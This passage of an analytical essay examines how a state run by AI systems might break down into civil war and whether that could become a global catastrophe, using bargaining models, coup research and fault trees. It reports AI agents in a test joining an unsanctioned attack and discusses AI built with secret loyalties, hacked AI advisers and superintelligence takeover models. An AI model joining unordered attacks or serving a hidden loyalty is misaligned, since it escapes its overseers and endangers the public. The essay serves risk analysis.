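so the militia fights if p(1 + n) > 1 + qn. With n = 1 this is the old rule. The table shows how high the militia's present chance must be before it prefers to fight.

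| What the restart gives the capital | Militia's later chance (q) | Winner keeps the prize for one later period | Winner keeps the prize for ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| Money to pay its soldiers | 0.3 | 0.65 | 0.36 |
| Money and an automated force | 0.05 | 0.60 | 0.14 |

In the bottom right-hand case, a militia with one chance in seven of winning would still fight, because it expects never to get another opportunity. If the cost of war rose to a whole period's revenue, the militia would still need only an 18% chance of winning to fight. These figures assume that its leaders care as much about the tenth year as the first and consider only their average gains. Real leaders also care about staying alive, and many would flee abroad at those odds.

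Powell's examples of disputes that can end in war include those over things that affect future bargaining power. The Golan Heights in 1967 are one example, because whoever holds the high ground can demand more later. A data centre that controlled an army would be an extreme case of the same kind.

Both sides might also overestimate their chances, since nobody has fought a civil war with such forces. A commander who has found a way to hack the other side's drones can't prove it without revealing the flaw, which the other side would then repair. The two sides could therefore find it very hard to agree on who would win, even if neither was bluffing.

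A faction that couldn't seize the system might destroy it. In the model, this removes the reason to fight, because nobody's chances change if the machines can't be restarted. But if the same data centre also ran the payroll, the attack would stop everyone's wages, and the other side would probably treat it as an act of war. A state could reduce this danger by running its armed systems and its payments on separate computers, so that engineers could get people paid without giving anyone control of the armed systems.

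### Officials and officers

People who already have access to an automated force would be the first able to seize it. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) argues that a head of state could press for military systems that put his orders first, and that someone with sole access to the best hacking tools could take over systems that others command. Developers could also give an AI a secret loyalty to one person, which tests might not detect.

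In one of Forethought's invented examples, robots replace soldiers during a crisis with a foreign rival. Their makers train them to follow both the law and the head of state, but don't make clear which comes first if the two conflict. A breakdown would make such conflicts much harder to resolve, because several parties would claim to have the law on their side. In the imaginary republic, these might include parliament, the officers in the capital and the northern governor. Forethought asks, but doesn't answer, what an AI should do when authorities disagree about what is legal. If the machines halted until the dispute was over, they would leave the streets unpoliced, but at least they wouldn't determine who won.

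Military units would be the next candidates to seize power. Forethought counts more than 200 successful coups between 1950 and 2010 and notes that a few battalions have sometimes been enough, if the plotters could stop the rest of the army from intervening. With automated units, a handful of officers might not need to persuade any soldiers to join them.

If a coup gave one group control of every machine within an hour, there might be nobody left who could fight a civil war against it. War is more likely if two commanders each control some of the machines, or if part of the army still consists of people. Forethought describes a scenario in which officers hack an AI adviser that most of the army uses, so that it tells everyone the coup already has broad support. If two factions did this at different bases, each half of the army could believe that the other half was about to join its side.

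Forethought's argument depends on AI that is better than the best human experts at planning, hacking and designing weapons, and Forethought says current systems are far from this. The officers in the imaginary republic didn't need AI this capable, because they only had to drive to the data centres and lock the doors. Forethought's report identifies weak points in a chain of command well, but it can't show how likely anyone is to exploit them.

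### AI companies

Critch and Tsimerman tell a story in which robotics companies fight their own governments. It runs roughly as follows:

1. Companies build robots that can mine, manufacture and make more robots, so they no longer depend on anyone outside.
2. Politicians can't agree on how to regulate them. Employees come to trust their company more than their country to protect them, and those who disagree resign.
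3. A foreign state's drones spy on one company, which destroys them and then attacks the foreign state without permission.
4. The company's own government sends in the police. The company launches a secret cyberattack on the government, which traces it and responds with military force.
5. Companies elsewhere take fright and fight their own governments, in what amounts to several civil wars at once.

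The second step is the most believable. People do become loyal to employers who protect them, and the resignation of moderates would leave each company more extreme. The argument depends mostly on the first step, which is much harder to accept. AI companies today depend on states for electricity, land, imported chips and courts that enforce their contracts. A government could cut the power to a rebellious company's data centre long before it needed to use military force.

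Russia's Wagner Group shows how much that dependence matters. This private military company had tanks and thousands of experienced fighters, but it relied on the state for most of its money and ammunition. In June 2023 it seized a military headquarters in Rostov and sent a column towards Moscow, then gave up within about a day in return for a promise of safety. Its leader, Yevgeny Prigozhin, died in a plane crash two months later. Many Western officials blamed the Kremlin, which denied it. A company with robots to make its own ammunition could have held out for longer, and anyone who remembered Prigozhin would be slow to trust a promise of safety.

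If an AI-governed state broke down, the company that supplied its AI system would be more likely to choose the winner than to fight. If only the company's engineers could restart the system, both factions would need them. The company could help one side, refuse both, or offer to restart only the payroll. Refusing both would still favour whichever side was stronger at the time.

### Foreign backers

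Foreign governments can already change the course of a civil war with drones and a few operators, without sending a large army. When Khalifa Haftar's forces attacked Tripoli in 2019, the United Arab Emirates supported them with Chinese-made drones. Turkey then sent its own drones, air defences and advisers to the government in Tripoli, and by June 2020 Haftar's forces had retreated from the city.

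A neighbour could supply armed machines to a faction in a collapsed AI-governed state, and might run them from its own territory. This would be quicker than training a militia and easier to deny, but the support would also be easy to withdraw. A faction that depends on it has a high chance of winning only while it lasts, which gives the faction another reason to fight now rather than negotiate. The neighbour could instead use its machines to guarantee a settlement, but both factions would have to believe that it was neutral.

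### Machines left running

Some weapons could keep operating when nobody is left in charge of them, as Turchin and Denkenberger warned about military drones. Critch and Tsimerman imagine a similar war between states whose leaders have programmed drone fleets to attack automatically if an enemy crosses certain lines. Each attack crosses another line, so the drones keep fighting even as the people in each country die out.

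Land mines are a crude form of automated weapon, and they can outlast the war they were laid in. Cambodia's wars ended in the late 1990s, but mines from them still kill people there. A mine can stay live for decades because it needs no fuel. A small drone's battery lasts less than an hour, and without technicians most of a drone fleet would be useless within weeks. Automated guns at a border or a data centre would remain dangerous for longer if they had their own power supply.

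Abandoned machines would seldom form a side in a civil war, because they have nothing to negotiate for. They could still help start one. If an unsupervised drone killed ten of a governor's men, he would have no way of knowing that nobody had ordered the attack, and he might retaliate against a rival.

AI systems may also do things together that nobody ordered. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) examined an incident in which about 700 of some 1,200 OpenAI agents under test joined an unsanctioned attack. Cotra's *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* (2026) describes one investigator's surprise at the scale. The incident is a serious warning for anyone who plans to rely on large numbers of AI agents, but the test was very different from a battlefield. The agents were programs running on computers that their owner could switch off.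 They did not have to find fuel or ammunition, cope with jammed communications or hold a city. Most weapons systems also have a narrower job and fewer ways to contact one another. The incident makes it harder to assume that armed machines would keep to their orders, but it provides little evidence about whether they could keep up a war.

### When AI strengthens the state and when it strengthens challengers

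AI could make states too strong, as the stability objection holds, but it could also make them too weak. *AGI, Governments, and Free Societies* (Bullock, Hammond and Krier, 2025) considers AI that can match skilled people at almost any mental task. It draws on Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson's argument that freedom survives only in a "narrow corridor" between a despotic state and an absent one. AI could push a country out of the corridor on either side. A government that adopts AI first can watch people and enforce rules far more easily. If companies, individuals and armed groups adopt it faster, they can use it to hide money, create false identities or organise an insurgency, and the government may lose the ability to govern them.

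Governments can be slow even when the technology works. Bullock and colleagues cite a trial in which a model flagged firms as fraudulent and inspectors confirmed that the firms didn't exist. The tax department still followed up late and inconsistently, because it had no clear procedure for acting on the results.

Hammond forecast a version of the absent state in a 2023 essay for the Foundation for American Innovation. The essay assumed that the American government would barely adapt. In his timeline, neighbourhoods buy their own drones and build private surveillance networks in the late 2030s. After 2040, many cities are run like companies and scan every vehicle at checkpoints, while militias roam the countryside. Countries have divided into police states, failed states and open societies with advanced digital governments, and strong countries conquer their failed neighbours.

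The essay is informed speculation, as Hammond says, and it concerns a government that adopts too little AI. An AI-governed state would instead begin on the despotic side of the corridor, because it adopted AI so early and widely. But if its systems failed, it could reach the absent side within days, since companies, militias and households might still have working AI while the government had none. The stability objection may therefore be right about such a state for decades and stop being right if its systems fail.

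Much also depends on which kind of machine wins battles. If winning requires the best AI models and enormous data centres, governments and their suppliers will have the advantage. If cheap drones with a small chip are nearly as good, challengers can build them in a garage. In Myanmar, groups resisting the military government that took power in 2021 used modified commercial drones to capture many of its outposts. The army later acquired more drones and jamming equipment, and recovered some of the ground. Challengers may keep such an advantage only until the government copies it, which a government that had stopped working could not do.

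### Divided command

Forethought recommends dividing control of military AI so that no single person can direct enough of it to stage a coup. Orders could pass through several officials or need the approval of several senior ones, perhaps with a judge able to veto them. Forethought also recommends using AI from more than one developer to build military systems, so that a secret loyalty or flaw in one company's AI wouldn't affect every system.

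A state can divide command by giving several people joint control of one force, or by creating separate forces under separate commanders. Political scientists call the second arrangement counterbalancing. Rulers who fear their armies have long used it, setting up presidential guards, militarised police or militias outside the army's command.

In *How to Prevent Coups d'État*, De Bruin studied such forces in 110 countries over fifty years and found that coups were less likely to succeed against rulers who used them. But in a Hamilton College interview, *De Bruin Book Addresses Hot Topic*, she explained that these forces don't deter coup attempts and can provoke them, because soldiers resent their new rivals. They also make an attempted coup more likely to grow into a civil war. She says the risk is highest where several independent forces are stationed near the centre of power.

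In *Trading coups for civil war* (2014), the political scientist Jonathan Powell likewise presents evidence that efforts to prevent coups generally raise the risk of civil war. Neither finding means that a presidential guard makes war probable, because the extra force raises the risk of an uncommon outcome. The Strategy Bridge's *#Reviewing How to Prevent Coups d’État* points out that De Bruin found coup attempts are not particularly likely to lead to civil war.

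A force built as a counterweight to the army can become a faction that is already armed and organized, as happened in Sudan. President Omar al-Bashir built up a paramilitary group, the Rapid Support Forces, partly to protect himself from his own army. The two forces overthrew him together in 2019 and went to war with each other in April 2023. They had been arguing over how soon the paramilitaries would merge into the army. The army wanted the merger done within two years, but the paramilitaries wanted ten. This is close to the situation in the model, because the paramilitaries were strong in 2023 and a quick merger would have left them with no force of their own.

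An AI-governed state could make the same mistake by accident. Suppose the army buys its drones from one supplier and the police buy theirs from another, to protect against shared flaws. If the government collapses, the army's commander and the police chief will each have a complete automated force that the other can't switch off. Mixing both suppliers' machines within every unit would be safer, though it would cost more and make repairs harder.

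Some of the evidence on counterbalancing may not apply to machines, because drones don't resent a better-paid presidential guard. Their commanders might, though, and soldiers about to lose their jobs to drones would. *Civil-Military Relations in the Aftermath of Coups* (2025) notes that dictators who split up their forces run a "significant risk of military retaliation". A ruler who created an automated guard would run the same risk until the guard was ready to fight.

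Joint control avoids creating a second army. Suppose five officials hold keys and any three can authorise the use of force. If each has a 10% chance of being out of reach in a crisis, at least three will be available about 99% of the time. If each also has a 10% chance of joining a coup, at least three will join a little under 1% of the time. Requiring all five keys would make a coup almost impossible, but the officials would be unable to authorise force in 41% of crises.

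These figures assume that the officials act independently, which they wouldn't do in a divided country. If three of the five came from the capital, the capital would control the whole force and the north would have none. The keys should therefore go to people from different regions and parties, so that no likely faction holds three. The machines would then stay locked during a civil conflict, and neither side would expect the other to gain them soon.

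A lock only delays the use of a weapon by whoever holds it. When the Soviet Union dissolved, Ukraine had about 1,900 strategic nuclear warheads on its territory, but Moscow kept control of the codes. Ukraine might eventually have bypassed them, but it gave up the warheads in return for security promises, which Russia later broke. A faction that held locked drones would have even more reason to try to bypass the lock, because replacing the software on a drone is much easier than rebuilding a warhead. The best time to reach a settlement would be the months before the faction got the drones working.

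### Human control of force

A government could also keep people in charge of its weapons. A rule that a human must approve every attack would achieve little by itself, just as an official who signs 400 benefit decisions a day doesn't really control them. The number of people matters more. A government with 2,000 drones needs 2,000 people willing to fire on a crowd if each drone requires its own operator, but only ten if one operator can direct 200 drones. A legal limit on how many machines one person may command would keep some of the restraint that *Gradual Disempowerment* predicts automation will remove.

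Forethought suggests that the machines could provide some restraint if their makers trained them to refuse illegal orders, including orders to join a coup. This could work well against a plot that everyone recognises as illegal. It would be less useful once the country had two governments. Whoever controlled the training could also change what the machines refused to do.

Human control is a military disadvantage. A state that needs 2,000 operators will react more slowly than a neighbour that needs ten, and both *Gradual Disempowerment* and Forethought expect this kind of competition to push governments towards automation. A government could limit the disadvantage by allowing full automation only against foreign weapons, such as incoming missiles, and requiring human crews for anything that could operate among its own citizens. Under this rule, a warship's missile-defence gun could be fully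 automated because it is difficult to turn on a crowd, but an armed drone would need a human crew.

Human crews would also make defection possible again. Police who can refuse to shoot protesters can also join a militia, as some Syrian soldiers did. A country that keeps people in its army therefore accepts some risk of civil war in exchange for protection against permanent oppression. This is probably worthwhile, because people can end a civil war and rebuild, but they might never get rid of a government that no longer needed anyone's obedience. The risk of civil war would be smaller if the crews' pay didn't depend on the AI.

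## From one country's war to a global catastrophe

A civil war that killed a million of the imaginary republic's nine million people would be a terrible national disaster. A global catastrophe would kill more than 800 million people but, unlike human extinction, could leave about 7.5 billion survivors.

Writers on extreme risks often merge these outcomes. In *The Era of Global Risk*, Beard, Rees and colleagues (2023) suggest separating extinction from existential risk, which also covers a permanent loss of humanity's potential. Their definition of a global catastrophe is wider than the one used here because it includes the failure of critical global systems. If every bank in the world stopped working for a month but few people died, that might meet their definition but not this one.

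### Death tolls of past civil wars

The Taiping war of 1850–1864, in which a religious movement tried to overthrow China's Qing dynasty, was among the deadliest civil wars known. In *Property Rights, State Capacity, and Social Capacity*, Lai, Xu and Yang put the toll at 20 to 30 million, including deaths from plague. The world had about 1.25 billion people in 1850, so the war killed around 2% of humanity. The toll is very uncertain because nobody has accurate population figures, as the historian Tobie Meyer-Fong explains in IFLScience's *You probably didn't learn about the deadliest civil war in human history*. Some Chinese scholars have suggested 70 million or more, but even 70 million would have been less than 6% of humanity.

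The Russian Civil War killed perhaps 7 to 12 million people between 1917 and 1922, mostly through hunger and diseases such as typhus. Estimates differ partly over how to count the famine of 1921–22, which killed about five million people as the fighting was ending.

Estimates for the Second Congo War, which began in 1998 and drew in several neighbouring armies, vary even more. In *Mortality in the Democratic Republic of Congo*, Coghlan, Ngoy and colleagues estimated 5.4 million excess deaths (deaths beyond the number expected in normal conditions) between August 1998 and April 2007. About 2.1 million came after the war formally ended in 2002. In the last of five surveys, violence directly caused only 0.4% of deaths. Most deaths were from infections, malnutrition or complications around birth, and almost half of the dead were children under five.

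The total depends heavily on how many people would have died anyway. The last survey covered 16 months, during which 2.2 people in every thousand died each month. In a population of 59.9 million, that means roughly 770,000 excess deaths if the normal rate was 1.4, but only about 190,000 if it was 2.0. The Human Security Report, from Simon Fraser University in Canada, argued for a baseline of 2.0, the rate in western Congo in 2000. Congo Research Group's *How many people really died in Congo* (2010) replied that the war had probably already raised the death rate in the west too. Critics of the surveys also argued that the first two had used unrepresentative samples, according to African Arguments' *Human Security Report* (2010). One study put the toll as low as 200,000, according to *The truth about six million deaths in DR Congo*, an opinion piece in The New Times.

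For comparison, *On the statistical properties and tail risk of violent conflicts* (Cirillo and Taleb, 2015) uses a middle estimate of 73 million deaths for the Second World War.

| War | Estimated deaths | Share of humanity at the time |
|---|---|---|
| Taiping war | 20–30 million | 1.6–2.4% |
| Russian Civil War | 7–12 million | 0.4–0.6% |
| Second Congo War and its aftermath | 0.2–5.4 million | Less than 0.1% |
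| Second World War | About 73 million | 3.2% |

The wars of China's Three Kingdoms period killed the largest share of humanity of any conflict in Cirillo and Taleb's data, which go back to AD 1. They may have killed 19%, but they lasted at least sixty years. Death tolls for early Chinese wars are also unreliable. Estimates for the An Lushan rebellion of the eighth century range from 8 to 36 million, and historians long relied on tax registers that shrank after the war. Some of the people missing from the registers may have been alive in areas where the state no longer collected taxes.

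Counts of battle deaths miss most of the harm. *Estimating indirect mortality impacts of armed conflict in civilian populations* compares countries with and without conflict from 1990 to 2017. Countries at war averaged 55 battle deaths a year per 100,000 people, but their civilian death rate was higher by 393 per 100,000. War doesn't explain the whole gap, because countries at war also tend to be poorer.

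### Why the largest wars are hard to predict

War sizes are heavy-tailed, meaning that most wars are small but a few are so large that they account for most of the deaths. Clauset (2019), in *On the frequency and severity of interstate wars*, illustrates this with people's heights. If Americans' heights varied as much as war sizes do but kept their current average, one American would be as tall as the Empire State Building and 180 million would be 17 centimetres tall.

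Clauset studied 95 wars between states from 1823 to 2003. Among those with at least 7,061 battle deaths, the chance that a war kills at least x people in battle is roughly proportional to

x^(−0.53).

The chance of a war of at least a given size falls by only about 31% when that size is doubled, for example from the size of the Second World War to twice that. Clauset estimates that, if the pattern hasn't changed since 1823, the chance of another war at least as large as the Second World War is 43% per century.

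A long period without an enormous war is weak evidence that one can't happen. Cirillo and Taleb calculate that the true average toll of a war is at least 1.5 times the recorded average, because the record is too short to include the largest possible wars.

The far end of the tail is very hard to estimate. Only 51 wars in Clauset's data are above the cutoff, and the exponent has a margin of error of 0.07. If the exponent were 0.46 instead of 0.53, the chance of a war with 800 million battle deaths would more than double. No war has had even a fortieth as many, so nobody knows whether the pattern continues that far. Nautilus' *Why our postwar long peace is fragile* reports that Clauset estimated a median wait of 1,339 years for a war with a billion battle deaths, with a 5% chance of waiting less than 400 years and a 5% chance of waiting more than 11,000.

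Civil wars seem less likely than wars between states to become extremely deadly. *Escalation dynamics and the severity of wars* (Clauset, Walter and colleagues, 2025) examines how battle deaths changed from year to year between 1946 and 2008. Each additional year of a war carried about a 10% risk that the fighting would become twice as deadly and a 1% risk that it would become ten times as deadly. But civil wars with more than about 500 battle deaths a year tended to become slightly less deadly the next year, while large wars between states showed no such tendency.

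They then simulated civil wars in four large countries. The most common result was around 50,000 battle deaths in China or India and 10,000 in the United States or Nigeria, though most simulations produced between 1,000 and a million. Even if a war killed a million people in battle and nine million through hunger and disease, the death toll would be only a little over 1% of the threshold for a global catastrophe.

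Their data start almost a century after the Taiping war and don't show why large civil wars tend to shrink. Perhaps rebels run out of recruits, in which case automated weapons could let a war keep growing. *Fat tailed distributions for deaths in conflicts and disasters* (2016) found exponents similar to Clauset's, but its data mix civil wars with wars between states, so they can't show how large a civil war could become without other countries joining in.

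### Losing control of nuclear weapons

Only nine countries have nuclear weapons, so this danger would arise only if one of them became an AI-governed state and then collapsed. The closest precedent is the Soviet Union, which had roughly 30,000 nuclear weapons when it dissolved in December 1991. Its strategic warheads were in Russia, Ukraine, Kazakhstan (about 1,400) and Belarus (about 80). The army had moved all the smaller battlefield weapons to Russia by May 1992. The last strategic warheads left Kazakhstan in 1995, and Ukraine and Belarus in 1996.

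No theft of a warhead has been confirmed. In 1997 the Russian general Alexander Lebed claimed that dozens of suitcase-sized bombs were missing, but the government denied it and none has been found. The weapons stayed secure largely because the specialist troops who guarded them kept obeying Moscow and the republics' leaders had agreed to a single command.

American money also helped. In late 1991 two US senators, Sam Nunn and Richard Lugar, persuaded Congress to let the Pentagon spend up to $400 million on securing and dismantling Soviet weapons. The programme paid for safer railway wagons, armoured covers for warheads in transit, and equipment to cut up missiles and bombers. It also supported housing for discharged officers and civilian work for weapons scientists. Over two decades it helped to deactivate about 7,600 warheads and destroy more than 900 long-range missiles. Without American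 help, Russia would probably still have moved many of the warheads, but more slowly and with worse equipment.

Nuclear material was much less secure than the warheads. In 1992 an engineer named Leonid Smirnov stole about 1.5 kilograms of highly enriched uranium from his workplace near Moscow, a little at a time. Police caught him by chance while they were following some of his acquaintances over stolen batteries. Matthew Bunn, a nuclear security specialist at Harvard, later described a Russian building that held 100 kilograms of the material and had no guard at night because the institute that ran it couldn't afford $200 a month for one.

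An AI-governed state could have the same problem if the guards' wages came from a payroll that had failed. It could protect itself cheaply by keeping a separate fund for their pay and a paper inventory of every warhead.

One stolen bomb could kill several hundred thousand people in a large city, far fewer than 800 million. Loss of control would become a global catastrophe only if it led to a nuclear war between states. In 2022 Lili Xia and colleagues estimated that smoke from 250 Hiroshima-sized explosions in India and Pakistan could leave more than 900 million people without food by the end of the second year. Their estimate assumes that countries stop trading food and that a lot of soot rises high into the atmosphere. In a 2018 study of a smaller exchange, Jon Reisner and colleagues at Los Alamos National Laboratory found that much less soot would rise that high.

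### When rival powers intervene

Foreign support can keep a civil war going when it might otherwise subside. Clauset and colleagues cite Afghanistan, where about 30,000 people a year died in battle while the Soviet Union and the United States supported opposite sides. After Soviet troops left, the figure fell to about 5,000. But intervention can also help end a war. According to Lai and colleagues, British weapons and foreign mercenaries helped the Qing defeat the Taiping.

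The greater danger is that outside powers fight each other. The Korean War began in 1950 between two governments that each claimed the whole country, and within months American and Chinese troops were fighting each other there. About three million people died, but the war did not spread beyond Korea and nobody used nuclear weapons. In Syria, American and Russian commanders set up a telephone line in 2015 to keep their aircraft apart.

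Rivals might find such restraint harder after an AI-governed state collapsed. If its data centres controlled an automated army, two neighbours could each send troops to stop the other from seizing that army. They would have little time to negotiate and might not know who had the authority to invite them in. Even so, a conventional war between the two would be very unlikely to kill a tenth of humanity.

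### Failures of food, power and medicine

The war in Congo shows that the loss of clinics and food supplies can kill more people than the fighting, but its death rates may not apply to a rich country. Many Congolese families could grow some of their own food, while people in a large modern city depend on deliveries and electric water pumps. But a rich country also has more food in its warehouses and better roads for bringing in help from neighbours.

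A supply failure confined to India or China would have to kill more than half of that country's population to become a global catastrophe. A failure in any other country would also have to kill many people abroad, most plausibly by cutting off exports of food, fertiliser or medicine.

Russia and Ukraine together supplied nearly 30% of the world's wheat exports before Russia's full-scale invasion in 2022. World food prices reached a record that March, and millions of people in poor countries had less to eat. But other exporters sold more, and Ukraine resumed shipping grain from its Black Sea ports in August. The world also keeps several months of grain in stock and feeds about a third of its harvest to animals, so governments could redirect some of that grain to people. One exporter's collapse could still kill many people who couldn't afford the higher prices, but a global catastrophe would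 probably require several large exporters to fail for more than a year.

### Several states with the same AI supplier

Governments that share an AI supplier could fail together, as ministries within one state could, but a shared supplier is not enough. They would also need to have these things in common:

- **A flaw.** The governments use the same model, or different models that rely on the same faulty component.
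- **A trigger.** An update, an attack or a withdrawal of service reaches every country before any of them can react to the first failure.
- **No way back.** None of them has an older version it can run or enough people to take over.

The year 2000 problem threatened many computers at once because they stored years as two digits and would all reach 1 January 2000 within a day of one another. But programmers knew the date years in advance and repaired the most important systems. A flaw in an AI system might appear without warning, so governments could protect themselves by installing each update on different dates. This would not help if a supplier stopped its service everywhere at once. To keep the service running, each country would need its own copy that it could run itself.

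Governments can lose a shared source of support without going to war. In 1989 Mikhail Gorbachev made clear that Soviet troops would no longer keep communist governments in power in Eastern Europe. Communist rule broke down in six countries within about a year, but only Romania had large-scale bloodshed, with about 1,100 deaths. In 2011 protests spread across more than a dozen Arab countries, of which Libya, Syria and Yemen fell into long civil wars.

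If one bad update stopped ten governments and each country then had a 20% chance of civil war, on average two of the ten would have one. If the risks were independent, the chance of war in all ten would be about one in ten million. They would not be fully independent, because weapons and refugees cross borders and neighbours with the same broken system couldn't send much help. But the shared software fault wouldn't give all ten countries the other conditions that make civil war more likely, such as ethnic divisions or a divided army.

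Even civil wars in every country might not kill enough people to reach the threshold for a global catastrophe. Macmillan's *Internal Problems*, a textbook chapter, puts China's population at more than 400 million by 1850, so the Taiping war killed perhaps 5 to 7% of the population. If every country lost the same share today, between 400 and 600 million people would die. That is below the threshold, although a breakdown of world trade could add many deaths.

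### Could the world recover?

In a 2020 essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, Luisa Rodriguez argued that even an extreme collapse would be very unlikely to lead directly to extinction. In one of her cases, a disaster kills 99.99% of humanity. The roughly 800,000 survivors would have far more stored food and tools per person than people do now. They would probably live in many separate groups, and humanity would survive if even a few groups learned to farm before their supplies ran out. If there were 100 groups, each with an independent 90% chance of dying out, the chance that all of them died out would be less than one in 30,000.

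Haydn Belfield's "Collapse, Recovery, and Existential Risk" (2023) also separates collapse from extinction and is fairly optimistic about recovery. History gives some support for this optimism. The Black Death killed perhaps a third to a half of Europe's people in about five years, yet most kingdoms survived it. In Hiroshima, some trams were running again three days after the atomic bomb.

The trams are weak evidence about a global collapse, because Hiroshima could get help from the rest of Japan. After a worldwide disaster, there might be nobody outside to send engineers or seed. Surviving groups might also fail together, since years of darkness after a nuclear war would ruin everyone's harvests at once. Later generations would find it harder to rebuild industry because people have already dug up most of the easily reached coal and oil. They could salvage metal from the ruins and burn charcoal,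 but probably couldn't match the scale of nineteenth-century industry.

Recovery can also be slow and uneven. The Chinese prefectures that the Taiping had occupied held 34.2% of the population of the areas studied in 1820 but only 22.7% in 2000, according to Naked Capitalism's *Stationary Bandits, State Capacity, and the Malthusian Transition* (2018). Lai and colleagues found lasting losses only in places that the rebels took before 1860. Most land deeds there had disappeared, and more fields lay idle after the war because farmers couldn't be sure who owned them. The rebels registered the farmers who worked the land in places they took later, and the population there recovered. Those places were also richer and had stronger local elites, so registration may not explain the whole difference. Still, the difference suggests that an AI-governed state could recover faster if people had readable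 copies of its land and property records.

None of these replies shows that a collapse would end in extinction. Sienicki and Sienicki argue that a case for extinction must explain why survival and adaptation would fail everywhere, including in places far from the original disaster. The breakdown of an AI-governed state does not meet that standard by itself, because there is no obvious way it would kill farmers and fishers on remote islands who never depended on the state's systems.

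## How catastrophic-risk researchers analyse such scenarios

Researchers who study extreme risks can't run experiments on the collapse of civilisation, so they sort imagined disasters into types, break them into steps and ask people how likely they are. They developed these methods mostly for other dangers, such as nuclear accidents or an AI that seizes power, so each method needs some adapting to fit the breakdown of an AI-governed state.

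### Sorting disasters into types

In 2018 Turchin and Denkenberger published a grid of AI catastrophes. The rows show how powerful the AI is, from today's narrow systems to one that has spread across a galaxy, and the columns show whose actions cause the disaster. People may make mistakes, attack others or take risks for profit, an AI may have bugs or harmful goals, or many parties may together produce a result that none of them wanted. Researchers can use a scenario's place in the grid to judge roughly how long people have to prepare and whom to watch.

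The imaginary republic fits at least three cells of the grid. Its corrupted payroll is an accident in critical infrastructure, a type of accident listed under human error. The ministries that let their clerks retire resemble people who adopt untested AI for gain, although the republic's systems had worked well for years. The war fits best under the interaction of many agents, the cell that also includes AI-driven unemployment. The cell for the halting of an AI ruler covers only an AI that already rules the world, so it excludes the republic, although it sounds like the closest match.

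Turchin and Denkenberger accept that accidents usually have several causes, but think one normally matters most and prevention should concentrate on it. For example, they thought the self-driving Uber that killed a pedestrian in 2018 clearly needed to get better at recognising pedestrians. A main cause is hard to identify in the republic. Without the payroll fault, the fuel cut could still have led to riots, and without the governor's militia, somebody else might have seized the depots. Letting the clerks go probably comes closest to a main cause, but ministers did it over fifteen years and meant no harm.

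Critch and Tsimerman use a decision tree to sort events by who, if anyone, intended to kill. Each event goes in the first branch that fits, starting with unintentional deaths, then deaths intended by states. They also borrow the legal idea of transferred intent, under which someone who shoots at one person and kills another is still a murderer. If a war meant to kill a few thousand soldiers ends up killing nearly everyone, those deaths therefore count as intentional.

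The tree covers only events that kill all or almost all humans, so applying it here means assuming, implausibly, that the republic's war spread that far. If most people died from the shelling and blockades, the event would be classified under states, since the officers who hold the capital are in effect the government. If most starved because the delivery software stopped before the fighting began, it would be classified as unintentional. In a real breakdown both would happen at once, and nobody could tell which deaths had which cause. The tree is more useful for assigning blame than for choosing a remedy, because a tested backup for the payroll and deliveries would help in either case.

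In *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks*, Chin (2025) describes each risk along seven dimensions. This scheme suits the scenario better because it doesn't require a single culprit.

| Dimension | What it distinguishes | The breakdown of an AI-governed state |
|---|---|---|
| Intent | Deliberate harm or accident | Accident, until the shelling starts |
| Competency | AI that succeeds at something harmful or fails at something useful | Success if people reject its decisions, failure if it stops working |
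| Entity | Humans, AI or both | Both |
| Polarity | One agent or many | Many |
| Linearity | A simple chain or feedback loops | Feedback loops |
| Reach | People involved or outsiders as well | Outsiders too, if the war crosses a border |
| Order | A direct effect or a reaction to one | Mostly a reaction |

Chin gives political instability after mass unemployment as an example of a reaction, or "second-order" effect, and notes that writers on AI risk often neglect such effects. Of the six risks in the paper, gradual loss of control most resembles the scenario, as both involve many agents and feedback loops. The scenario is also a second-order effect, like geopolitical risk, in which a race to develop AI leads to war.

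Chin also divides each risk into a hazard, an event that releases it and the harm that follows, so that people can look for a safeguard at each stage. In the republic, the hazard was a payroll that nobody could run by hand, the event was a software fault, and the harm was seven weeks without wages. A fire or a supplier's bankruptcy could have had the same result. When many events could release a hazard, reducing the hazard makes more sense than guarding against each event.

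### Fault trees

A fault tree starts with a disaster and works down through the events that could cause it. Engineers use fault trees to study the safety of nuclear power stations. An AND gate means that all the events below it must happen, while an OR gate means that any one of them is enough. For example, a hospital loses power if the mains fail AND its generator fails. The generator fails if it has no fuel OR its starter motor is broken.

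Barrett and Baum (2016), in *A Model of Pathways to Artificial Superintelligence Catastrophe*, drew a fault tree for an AI that becomes far more intelligent than people and takes control from them. *Risk assessment at AGI companies* (2023) cites their model in its review of methods from other safety-critical industries. Six conditions must all hold for the catastrophe to happen:

- An AI can reach superintelligence by improving itself.
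- Somebody builds an AI that can do this.
- Attempts to contain it fail.
- Attempts to give it safe goals fail.
- It doesn't develop safe goals of its own accord.
- Nothing deters it from causing harm.

The republic's war cannot appear in this tree because the republic's AI does not meet the first condition. This exclusion is reasonable in a model of AI takeover, but a government that used the tree as a checklist for all AI catastrophes would miss the breakdown.

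A small tree for the breakdown scenario has an AND gate at the top, because all five claims must hold:

1. A state delegates most of its governing to AI systems.
2. That government loses consent or stops working. (OR: people reject it, a fault stops it, someone attacks it, a supplier withdraws, or ministers switch off a system they distrust.)
3. People can't take over in time. (OR: they are too few, they have lost the skills, they can't use the records, or they lack the legal power.)
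4. Armed groups form AND fail to agree.
5. The violence grows to a catastrophic scale. (OR: it leads to a nuclear war, it cuts off world food supplies for more than a year, or many states break down together.)

The second claim can come true in five ways, the third in four and the fifth in three, which gives 5 × 4 × 3 = 60 routes to the top of the tree. Retraining officials closes the 15 routes that depend on lost skills but leaves the other 45. A government that keeps enough people, skills, records and legal powers closes all 60. This is a reason to maintain all four, since neglecting any one of them leaves 15 routes open.

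Sometimes an analyst doesn't know whether to use an AND gate or an OR gate. Barrett and Baum mark such places "AND/OR?" and suggest giving each gate a probability. Suppose an AI government has a 30% chance of losing consent and an independent 30% chance of a technical failure. If either is enough to bring it down, the chance of collapse is 1 − 0.7², or 51%. If it can survive one but not both, the chance is 0.3², or 9%. An analyst who thought the two gates equally likely would use the average, 30%.

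Barrett and Baum also add boxes for decisions, such as setting up boards to review risky research, with arrows to the events that each decision could affect. In the republic, a yearly drill in paying pensions by hand would have arrows to lost skills and unusable records, but none to lost consent, because the drill wouldn't make northerners object any less to a fuel cut.

Ordinary fault trees don't handle loops well. In the republic, anger led to a fire, the fire led to unpaid wages, and unpaid wages caused more anger. Ordinary fault trees also leave out time, so a one-day outage and a seven-week outage look the same unless the analyst draws them separately.

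### Multiplying the steps

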